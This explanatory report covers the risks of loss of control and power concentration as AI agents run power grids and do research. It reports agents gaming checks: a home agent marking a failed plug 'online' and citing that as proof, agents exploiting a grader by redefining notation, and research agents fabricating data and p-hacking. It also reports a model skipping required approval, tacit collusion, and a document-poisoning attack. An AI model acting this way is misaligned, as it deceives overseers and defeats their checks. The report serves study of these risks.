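# Loss of control and concentration of power when many AI agents run critical infrastructure and scientific research

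## What would it mean for many AI agents to run infrastructure and do science?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings, with little human input between steps. Most agents now in use are built around a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and can also write code and draw up plans. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes the cycle in which agents work. The model plans, the software around it turns the plan into an action, and the outcome becomes input for the next round of planning.

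Organisations are now using agents in critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as electricity, water, transport, communications, health care and finance whose disruption endangers safety or the economy. MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption*, a news report from May 2026, describes growing use of agents in infrastructure and defence. The guidance it covers, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is intended partly for infrastructure operators. Laboratories are also giving agents research to carry out.

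People might lose control of the agents, meaning that nobody could correct or stop them any more. Or a few people or organisations might keep control, which would concentrate power by letting them decide matters that once needed the consent or cooperation of many.

### A grid with agents at every level

The electricity grid is a good place to see both. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, chose it as a case study because it joins a fast-moving market to physical equipment, so that a failure can cut off power as well as cost money. They divide the grid into four levels and imagine agents at each:

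- At the bottom are homes. A household with solar panels and a battery both buys and sells electricity, and a home energy management system schedules the heating, the washing machine and the battery to keep the bill low and the rooms comfortable.
- Aggregators are companies that bundle many homes into a "virtual power plant". Their agents shift consumption away from the evening peak and sell that flexibility on the wholesale market.
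- Grid operators run the high-voltage and local networks. Their agents forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants, spot lines that are about to overload, and allocate reserves (plants and batteries standing by in case something fails).
- Cross-border links join national grids into a continental one. Agents here trade power between countries and help to hold the shared frequency steady.

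At the upper levels, the control room's supervisory control system collects voltages, flows and frequencies from sensors and sends commands back. This is operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as switches, pumps and valves. Nine government agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for such systems. The dangers it lists include models that gradually stop matching the physical process they represent, and AI that bypasses a safety procedure.

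An AI agent can influence how infrastructure is run without directly controlling any equipment. *SoK*, a survey of AI security in infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes an assistant that reads manuals, fault tickets and network maps and then recommends what to do. A tired operator facing many alarms may accept the recommendation without checking it.

Much of this is still imagined. Darius and colleagues say plainly that they assume the agents at the upper levels, and that human operators with specialised software run the backbone of the grid today. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms in mid-2026, found that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another, outside coding tools that hand subtasks to helper agents. (The firms they list are marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups, so the finding may not carry over to utilities.)

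Agents can affect one another without being deliberately connected. Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one in which more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. They can do this through messages or shared files or, on a power grid, through the price and frequency of electricity. For example, if two home energy systems in different cities both start charging batteries at midnight, each changes the grid conditions for the other, even though they exchange no messages.

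Divided ownership makes this harder to manage. The household's agent may come from the maker of its battery, the aggregator is a private firm, and the network operator answers to a regulator. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, as inside a control room. Several organisations may accept a common set of rules, as in a power market. Or agents may meet on the open internet, where no authority governs them all. Any one organisation can see and fix less by itself when the agents share less governance.

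### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in groups of AI agents by what the agents' objectives are and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share an objective. Suppose a power station trips and the grid loses 600 megawatts. Two neighbouring operators each have an agent whose only objective is to restore the balance between supply and demand. Under one convention, the area with the fault replaces the whole loss, and under another, the two areas split it evenly. Either convention works if both agents follow it. But if the agent in the affected area expects a split and adds 300 megawatts, while its neighbour expects that area to cover everything and adds nothing, the grid stays 300 megawatts short.

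Hammond and colleagues produced a failure of this type with simulated cars. They trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers created the clash deliberately and used models that are now old, and a single message between the cars could have prevented the failure. They expect this kind of failure to become rarer as agents communicate better, but they do not expect the same of conflict or collusion, where the agents' objectives themselves conflict with the result people want.

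Conflict, in their usage, is any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none, whether or not the agents fight. On the grid, for example, electric cars might compete for a few charging points. Each car's agent serves its owner, but together the agents overload the local cable, and then nobody can charge.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, built a small version of this contest. Seven agents running small language models repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity. When the resource had room for only one user and the agents could learn and form groups, it overloaded 91.5% of the time, yet the most successful type of agent "won" 84.2% of its rounds. The scoring largely explains how both figures could be so high. An agent scored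 a point for holding back whenever the resource overloaded, so in at least three-quarters of rounds the most successful agents won by going without the resource.

Johnson also found that the simplest agents, which only flipped a coin, caused the least overload when capacity was scarce. But the comparison favored them, because Johnson had set the coin's odds to the ratio of capacity to agents, which the learning agents didn't have. Still, larger models do not obviously fix the problem. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language-model agents sharing a limited resource coordinated no better than humans or simple baselines.

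Collusion is unwanted cooperation between agents. The bidding agents of two aggregators might each learn that raising an offer is profitable because the other follows, and so push up the price of electricity without any agreement between the firms. Economists call this tacit collusion. Hammond and colleagues are at least as worried about safety schemes that rely on agents not cooperating. If a grid operator has one agent draft switching plans and a second agent check them, the check provides little protection once the second agent starts approving whatever the first one drafts.

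### Why testing agents one at a time falls short

Either agent in the 600-megawatt example would pass a test on its own, because each correctly follows a sensible rule. The fault comes from how the two interact. The basic problem with testing agents one at a time is that a test fixes the agent's surroundings, whereas on the grid a large part of those surroundings consists of other agents that react to it.

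Experiments support this, at least for language models in artificial settings. Darius and colleagues cite work in which the behaviour of a group of models could not be predicted by adding up the results for each member. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which agents interact can substantially alter the group's decision, even with the same models and instructions. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) raises a more worrying possibility, that agents which avoid deceptive coalitions when evaluated alone may form them inside some communication networks. This is a hypothesis, so it should carry less weight than the measured results.

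Individual tests are still useful. Reid and colleagues point out that many group failures begin as one agent's mistake that others then repeat or amplify. A good individual test can catch that original mistake. Testing the whole group could catch the remaining failures, but this is difficult on the grid because no single party holds all the agents. A supplier can also update an agent overnight, so the group running today may differ from the one that passed yesterday's test.

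How much this matters depends on how far a failure spreads. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails, not just one part of it. Darius and colleagues trace the term to finance, where it meant the collapse of an entire market. A home system that heats water at the wrong hour costs one household some money, but a million doing so at the same minute could threaten the grid.

### What counts as losing control

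Loss of control has no settled definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on how capable the AI must be and whether people could ever recover. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that deviates from its designers' rules, which would cover many ordinary software faults. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by an international group of scientists, limits the term to cases where advanced AI systems end up operating "outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control".

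The last clause excludes failures that people can still correct. A forecasting agent that overestimates the wind every morning performs badly, but the operator can notice and replace it. If an agent opens the wrong circuit breaker and blacks out a city, the accident may be deadly, but engineers can still disconnect the agent and restore supply. In a cyberattack, a person is still in command, but that person is the attacker. Thapa and colleagues imagine an attacker who corrupts the documents that the control-room assistant reads, so that it recommends a dangerous switching action. The operator has been deceived but has a clear way to regain control, by removing the attacker and cleaning the documents.

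The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, similarly treats unreliable performance and loss of control as separate kinds of malfunction, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Any of these events could still turn into a loss of control. Stix and colleagues allow for two triggers: misalignment, where a system pursues something its makers did not intend, and simple malfunction. They also grade loss of control by severity and persistence instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control is hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

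Most of what could go wrong on the grid described here would fall into the first two degrees. The middle degree is hard to classify under the Singapore wording. If operators could regain control only by switching off every agent and leaving the country without power for two weeks, whether that counts as a "clear path" would be partly a judgement about how much hardship a society would accept.

### Why science belongs in the same picture

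A research agent may never send a command to a substation, but like the agents that run the grid, its effects reach far beyond the people who operate it. When an agent at one laboratory finds a flaw in a communication protocol that substations use, the finding matters to every utility with that equipment. If planners in a dozen countries adopt an agent's faulty model of how batteries behave during a disturbance, their plans will all contain the same error, and they may miss it if their checks use the same model.

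Research also changes what infrastructure can withstand. Better forecasts and battery materials make a grid sturdier, while new methods of attack make it more vulnerable. Attackers have the advantage in timing because much of the equipment is old and runs continuously, which leaves operators few opportunities to test a repair. Thapa and colleagues list cheaper attacks and shorter warning among the main consequences of new AI capabilities for infrastructure. A safety assessment of the grid can therefore go out of date even if nothing on the grid has changed. A discovery also can't be reversed the way an operator can reopen a breaker, because stopping the agent that made it doesn't remove the knowledge from people who have read the result.

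### Control lost, and control kept by too few

Loss of control and concentration of power can occur separately. Picture the grid some years on, with agents in ten million homes and at several hundred aggregators, all adjusting to one another every few seconds. They settle into a pattern that wears out batteries early and leaves two regions without power most evenings. Any owner can switch off one agent, but that changes nothing and raises the owner's bill. Switching them all off would remove the balancing that the grid now relies on, and the engineers who used to do it by hand have retired. People have no clear way back. Yet nobody planned this and nobody profits from it. (If the dependence builds up across many institutions, researchers speak of gradual disempowerment.)

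The same grid could instead get all its agents from a single supplier. Every agent would follow the directions of the supplier's managers, who could update or stop any of them within minutes. Under the Singapore wording, there would be no loss of control. But in a shortage, a few managers could choose which region lost electricity and what the others paid for it. They would no longer need the engineers who might have refused or the competing firms that would have had to agree.

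A milder version of this arrangement is already before the American courts. Darius and colleagues point to RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software and reportedly held up to 80% of the market in some segments. Landlords who shared data through its product and followed its recommendations allegedly raised rents together without any explicit agreement. Those claims are contested, and recommending a rent gives a supplier far less control than deciding who has electricity. But on the grid, one supplier could likewise link aggregators that look like competitors.

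## Which infrastructure tasks do AI agents already do, and how well?

Electricity companies already use AI agents, mainly to prepare information for the people who make the decisions. Agents with more authority are mostly still being tested.

Suppose a power line is about to overload. An agent with the least authority only advises the operator, by warning of the overload and suggesting a remedy. An agent that runs studies also simulates the network to test each remedy. An agent that acts after approval prepares the switching command and waits for the operator to accept it, while one that acts alone sends the command without waiting.

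Protective relays have long opened circuit breakers on the power grid without human approval, but they follow fixed rules. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents can create new sequences of actions and change tactics as they go. The survey covers power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. Across these fields, it finds a gap between what real operation requires and what researchers' benchmarks test.

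### How much AI utilities use

Utilities report growing use of AI, but much of it may not involve agents. NextEra, a large American power company, says AI saved it $20 million by improving decisions about which plants to run and when, according to Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, says better forecasts save it up to $100,000 an hour. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and a program that only predicts tomorrow's demand is not an agent. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service as common uses, but these may not involve agents either.

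Official figures on how utilities use AI could soon improve, at least in New York. On 17 September 2026 the state's regulators launched an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities will have to report on their AI twice a year, which *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) describes as one of the first such requirements in the country. For now, the adoption figures that researchers quote tend not to measure utilities' use of AI specifically. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications will contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% a year earlier. The forecast covers business software in general,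 so we can infer very little from it about control rooms.

In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that few utilities could reconstruct what an AI system did, what information it used and why it acted. This is one person's judgement, but it fits the broader argument in *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

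### Agents that advise

The clearest case of agents in daily use is at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Owners of power plants and lines send it a request before they take equipment out of service for maintenance. Staff must check that each request is complete and that the grid can manage without the equipment. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of the system operator, compares this work to airport security because one bad entry can have serious consequences.

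The volume is large. Every day brings more than 500 new requests for power plants and 200 for transmission equipment, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time, according to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. The system operator now uses several agents for this work, supplied by the software company OATI:

- A "workflow" agent reviews the next day's requests each night and flags anomalies.
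- An "advisor" agent answers questions about operating procedures and past requests, with citations.
- A "recon" agent watches critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change.

Other agents combine these functions, and all the agents share context through a coordinating program. Each night, they process more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. People make the final decisions and can see the evidence behind each recommendation.

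The reviewers start after the agents finish and still have to decide, so comparing the eight minutes with the 40 hours, a 300-fold difference, overstates how much faster the work now goes. Khuhro is also an executive at OATI, and gives the agents' speed but no error rate. For a system like this, the most important number is probably how many dangerous requests the agents fail to flag, because a reviewer with hundreds of requests may look less closely at the ones that seem safe. When the audience at an industry panel asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing the agents with older methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence.

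OATI expects to eventually have hundreds of agents available on the platform, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*.

Other advisory systems are at earlier stages, or their makers have published less about them. DISTRIBUTECH's *How Generative AI Can Enhance Utility Network Operations Centers* (2026) describes Southern California Edison's plan for an assistant to help staff handle faults in the utility's telecoms equipment. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents a US national laboratory's tool for interpreting control-room alarms. The tool runs on a local model so that data doesn't have to leave the site.

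### How an agent carries out a grid study

Most grid studies rest on a power-flow calculation. Engineers know roughly how much power each plant will produce and how much each area will use, and they want to know the voltage at every node (a point where lines meet) and the flow on every line. At each node $i$, the power entering the network must satisfy

$$P_i = V_i \sum_j V_j \left( G_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) + B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j) \right)$$

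$V$ is the size of the voltage at a node, $\theta$ is its angle (how far its alternating wave runs ahead of or behind the others), and $G$ and $B$ describe the lines between nodes. Each node's equation includes its neighbours' voltages, so a program has to solve all the equations together, along with a matching set for reactive power. The program starts from a guess, measures how far the equations are from balancing, corrects the guess and repeats.

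Language models do this arithmetic badly, so Rojas and colleagues leave it to PandaPower, a conventional open-source solver. One of their examples goes as follows:

1. A user asks the agent, in ordinary English, to load a standard 14-node test network, run a power flow and report any voltages outside the limits.
2. The model turns this into three commands and sends the first, which loads the network.
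3. The second command starts the solver, which finds a solution after four rounds of correction.
4. The third compares each voltage with the permitted range, 95% to 105% of its nominal value. Three nodes are too high, at 106.2%, 107% and 109%.
5. The model writes these results up for the user.

Rojas and colleagues let the agent report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed a check. To test the models without a tool, they gave three recent ones the data for a 118-node network and no solver. The models misjudged the flow on each line by 54 to 99 megawatts on average. With the solver, the error was below 0.003 megawatts. This small error is expected because the reference answers came from the same solver, but it shows that the models reported the solver's numbers accurately.

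GridDebugAgent, another system by Rojas and colleagues, tries to fix problems in a power network as well as report them. It examines the network, makes a change such as lowering a generator's voltage or cutting some demand, and runs the solver again. It repeats this until the problems are gone or it reaches 50 rounds. The researchers tested it on 39 scenarios, 13 on each of three standard networks, including lost lines, overloads and cases where the solver found no solution.

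| Network | GridDebugAgent: fully repaired | Baseline: fully repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 8 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| 30 nodes | 6 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| 57 nodes | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Total | 17 of 39 | 3 of 39 |

GridDebugAgent also cut the total number of limit violations from 497 to 237, while the baseline cut it only to 475. But the baseline was a language model that had to choose a single repair without running any simulation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the solver and how much from having many attempts. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and a current one might well do better. The decline with size is still a concern because a national transmission grid has thousands of nodes.

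An agent can also fix a problem correctly but explain it wrongly. Rojas and colleagues report one success in which a line is out of service, two nodes have voltages of 107% and 109%, and the agent brings both within limits. Its summary attributes the high voltages to the lost line. Yet in the 14-node example above, the same two nodes have the same voltages with every line working. If both examples use that network, as the matching numbers suggest, the lost line wasn't the cause. The solver confirmed the final voltages, but nothing checked the agent's explanation, which an engineer might later act on.

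Grid companies are now trying such agents on their own networks. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026), a paper by two employees of RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, describes software that connects agents to the company's simulator. In first tests, on standard networks and on RTE grids of real size, an agent completed a study of what happens when any single component fails. Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often the agent succeeds. A large study produces more output than a language model can handle at once, so the software filters or condenses the results first. The full results remain available, but someone has to think to request them.

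Duke Energy, an American utility, already uses AI to run power-flow simulations, according to Latitude Media, though that need not involve an agent.

### Agents that act after approval

In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) built an agent for a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The twin is a computer model that receives measurements from the real grid. Ordinary software sits between the language model and the twin and enforces four rules. Only tools on an approved list can run, and each request has a maximum number of steps. An action that changes the system, sends a notification or starts an outside process needs the operator's approval, which covers only that exact action and works only once. The software itself inserts every number in an answer from the calculation results.

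The agent completed 93.7% of its tasks in 590 runs with the main model. In a separate set of 1,416 runs with four models, including many with inputs designed to mislead the agent, all four rules held every time. When the researchers removed the software layer, the same model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required it, and the calculations supported the numbers in only 39.2% of its answers. The restraint came from the surrounding software, so it would be unwise to expect it from the model alone.

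The approval rule limits what an agent can do without permission but doesn't improve its proposals. The agent still failed about one task in sixteen, and an operator who has seen fifteen good proposals in a row may approve the next one without much thought (automation bias).

### Agents that act alone

Utilities have been slow to let AI control the grid in real time on its own, according to *Market Insight*, a report by the consultancy Verdantix that cites security, regulatory and operational risks. Homes may get such agents sooner, since a household can install one without asking a grid operator.

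*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, Oregon State University, November 2026) tested how well AI agents manage a home during a power cut. The test used Home Assistant, a home-automation platform that runs in millions of homes, with simulated devices. Each agent had to charge an electric car before the outage, use the car's battery to keep critical devices running during it, and restore everything afterwards. When power returned, some devices came back switched off, wrongly set or unreachable.

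Nine models were tested in three cases, with four hours' warning, one hour's warning and no warning. Each model ran 15 variations of each case, once with simple instructions and once with instructions rewritten by an optimisation program, for a total of 810 runs. With the simple instructions, the share of faulty devices that the agents fixed ranged from 20% to 96%. One of the best models, qwen3.8-27b, fixed 94%.

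Rewriting the instructions had a cost. For six of the nine models it left more charge in the car but less power for critical devices such as medical equipment. The loss of critical power was largest for qwen3.8-27b:

| Warning | Critical demand met, before → after rewriting | Battery left, before → after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours | 100% → 84% | 38% → 42% |
| One hour | 77% → 55% | 16% → 24% |
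| None | 75% → 47% | 7% → 16% |
| Average | 84% → 62% | 20% → 28% |

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez set 30% as the charge a household needs to evacuate by car. With four hours' warning, the average charge was already above 30% before anyone rewrote the instructions. With less warning, the average was below 30% both before and after the rewrite. The rewrite may have raised some individual runs above 30%, but judging by the averages, the household gave up a lot of critical power for very little added safety.

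Several agents made mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. One switched off a fridge labeled "critical". Another treated a disaster alert as a software bug and started writing a bug report.

These results come from one test home. The models, which Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez call medium to large, are small compared with the most capable ones now available, and a stronger model might avoid many of the errors. But a home agent may have to work without an internet connection, which favours models small enough to run on a household computer, such as qwen3.8-27b. Each run also included only one home, so the study could not show what happens when many such agents respond to the same outage.

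In the most worrying failure, a television's smart plug did not reconnect. The agent, running on gpt-5-mini, sent a message that changed the plug's recorded status to "online", and later used that status as proof that the plug was working. It could do this because it could write to the same record that it used to check its work. GridDebugAgent could not have passed its test this way, because the researchers judged each repair by rerunning the solver. A false entry for a television plug does little harm, but the same method would work on a medical device, and any other program that relied on the record would treat the device as working.

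## What changes when AI agents carry out scientific research?

The home agent marked a plug as "online" and then relied on its own entry as evidence that it had succeeded. A research agent is often in the same position. It may propose the hypothesis, write the code that tests it, analyse the results and draft the paper. Someone who reads only the paper has to trust all the earlier steps.

Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2 both work roughly like this and run machine learning experiments. The AI Scientist was the first AI system to have an original paper accepted by peer review, according to the website Library Learning Space.

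### How agents do research

Mathematics has some of the best-documented cases. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes new results on ten problems, in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity, that the company obtained in 2026 with an unreleased version of its Astra model. The work had three stages:

1. The model looked for an argument. The text it processed to find all ten would cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charges for its Sol model, or $200 per problem.
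2. People working with the same model turned the arguments into manuscripts.
3. The model rewrote each argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

The model wrote both the argument and its Lean version, but Lean's checker did the final check. The checker is a conventional program that accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules, whoever wrote it.

In other fields, agents often use simulations, much as the grid agents use a power-flow solver. An automated laboratory works with real materials instead. Software picks a recipe, robots weigh and mix the ingredients, instruments measure the product, and the software uses the measurement to pick the next recipe. A well-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its builders reported in 2023 that it had attempted 58 new compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them.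 Furnaces and instruments limit the pace of such a laboratory, so it can't speed up as much as mathematics can.

The US government wants AI agents to do more scientific research. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and told the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI agents in one platform. He also gave the department 240 days to review which federal laboratories could run experiments directed by AI. This suggests the government did not yet have complete information about its own automated laboratories.

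### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases.

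OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Checking a result takes far longer. If a specialist needed one week per manuscript, which is probably optimistic for hard problems, one person would need about 14 years to check all 722. Mathematicians could share the work, but few people are qualified to judge any given paper.

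OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error broke an argument in one manuscript, on which the other two depended. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal in frontier mathematics. That makes 17 known problems among 722 manuscripts, a low rate, but it includes only errors found in the first four days.

None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. About 45% of the 722 papers included such code. OpenAI had warned readers about the papers without it, acknowledging in notes quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

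Lean code settles whether a proof is correct, but a person still has to confirm that the code proves the right theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not contain the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. Its code proves a corollary from the paper, which the Xena post describes as impressive in itself, but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

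Mathematics is still in a good position. A theorem may take a few lines to state and a hundred pages to prove, so experts have much less to do if they only need to read the statement. No researcher can personally verify every result, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a way around that limit. OpenAI has promised to add more Lean code, which could make the remaining manuscripts much easier to trust.

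### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

Mathematicians also have to make sure that nobody can tamper with the statement. Google DeepMind's paper *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes what can happen otherwise, based on an experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 problems. Clark summarises the paper in detail in *Import AI 472*, an AI newsletter.

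All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their instructions forbade cheating. They could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof that the grading program accepted. The problems ranged from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent discovered a flaw in the grader, and within another 27 minutes the group had exploited it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

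The trick was to redefine mathematical notation inside a submission. As a simplified example, suppose a problem asks for a proof that one quantity is greater than another. An agent could redefine the "greater than" sign so that it holds between any two numbers, and the proof would then take one line. A grader that only compares the wording of the theorem with the original would not detect the change.

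Nine agents used the trick without hesitation, and five more resisted at first and then adopted it. Problems left the pool once they were solved, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the problem to one that cheated. Some agents also saw fake proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat of rejection was a bluff.

Another 24 agents refused to cheat. They warned others, filed bug reports and proposed repairs to the grader, and one stopped working in protest. The remaining 62 never noticed the flaw. The objectors outnumbered the 14 that cheated but could not stop them, because no person was monitoring the bug reports and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

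This was a case study with one model and a flawed grader, so it gives little idea of how often agents would cheat elsewhere. Competition for problems probably made the cheating worse. The case is still a warning for any laboratory that plans to have agents check one another, because bad results entered the library that all the agents used even though many of them recognised the results as bad.

### Laboratory results are harder to check

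In the DeepMind case, a person who looked at a fake proof could see that it was fake, but bad experimental results can look just like good ones. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues examined Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2 and found that both made up data. Both systems also ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome, which scientists call p-hacking. According to Library Learning Space, this misconduct is hard to spot and takes a lot of detective work to find.

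P-hacking can turn pure chance into an apparent discovery. Scientists often accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. If an agent runs 20 independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If a researcher runs 20 tests and reports only the one that succeeded, readers can't know about the other 19. Agents make this problem worse because they can so easily run another test. The remedy is to keep a log of every run somewhere the agent can't edit it.

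Honest errors can be just as difficult to find. The A-Lab identified its products by X-raying the powders and having software interpret the patterns. The robots may have mixed and heated everything correctly, but Leeman and colleagues (2024), who examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They found the automated interpretation unreliable. They also argued that the predictions often ignored disorder, meaning that different elements can share the same positions in a crystal, so known materials appeared to be new.

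Several agents might work from the results of such a laboratory. One could add the misidentified compound to a database, another could use the database to choose materials for a grid battery, and a third could review the choice by consulting the same database. All three would agree, but their agreement would add no evidence because it comes from a single measurement. If they also run on the same model, they may overlook the same things. To catch the error, someone has to make the material again or measure it another way, whereas in mathematics Lean could reject a bad step at any point in the chain.

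Automated laboratories could make experiments easier to reproduce, because a robot can record exactly what it did and repeat it. Human scientists often struggle to reproduce each other's work from a written description. But laboratories would have to reserve machine time for repeating old experiments instead of using it to produce new results.

### Discoveries that weaken existing protections

A correct result can also cause trouble. AI models have become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. Cryptography protects bank payments and private messages, and it can let a substation confirm that a command came from the control room.

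Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two weaknesses, neither of which affected any system in use. More serious findings stayed private for longer. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

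The public learned of this within about a week, in several announcements that are easy to confuse:

- **30 November 2026.** Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that independent cryptographers considered it impractical.
- **2 December.** The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other federal offices revealed that AI companies had found problems in some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report. The NSA also urged operators of classified and military networks to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster.
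- **5 December.** OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published, that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These do not affect the US government's quantum-resistant standards, so they are different from the attack announced on 30 November.

Reports conflict on whether the government asked the companies to pause the research. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration did, and that it is unclear whether all of them complied. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on 8 December the NSA denied asking for a pause. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and begun adding safeguards to keep the models from helping to develop new attacks. They are also keeping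 their methods secret.

The case for a pause is that a company can't lose discoveries it hasn't made. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. The companies reply that the weaknesses have always existed, that other countries' laboratories could find them too, and that finding them early gives defenders time to act. The companies' own experience supports the claim about other laboratories, because if two companies separately found weaknesses within months, a third well-equipped group probably could too.

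I'd expect the answer to depend on whether defenders can replace the old cryptography before someone else finds the same weaknesses.

OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their systems to quantum-resistant encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they previously intended. This will be harder for infrastructure operators because their equipment is old and runs constantly.

Secrecy also makes the findings harder to check. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. But anyone who has the code can misuse it. The companies reduce this danger by withholding their methods, but outsiders must then rely on the companies' own account of how serious the weaknesses are. Withholding the methods also leaves a few firms with knowledge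 that the rest of the world lacks.

### Agents that help to build their successors

Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist do research on machine learning, the field that produces new AI models. Stix and colleagues list AI research and development as a high-stakes setting, alongside critical infrastructure and the military. The concern is that a fault in today's agents could pass into the models they help build.

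This could happen through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If agents write the grader, it could have a flaw like the one in the DeepMind experiment, where the grader accepted solutions to 71 problems and 34 of those solutions were fake. If a developer trained a new model on those solutions, 48% of its training examples would show cheating. The new model might then help to write the next grader.

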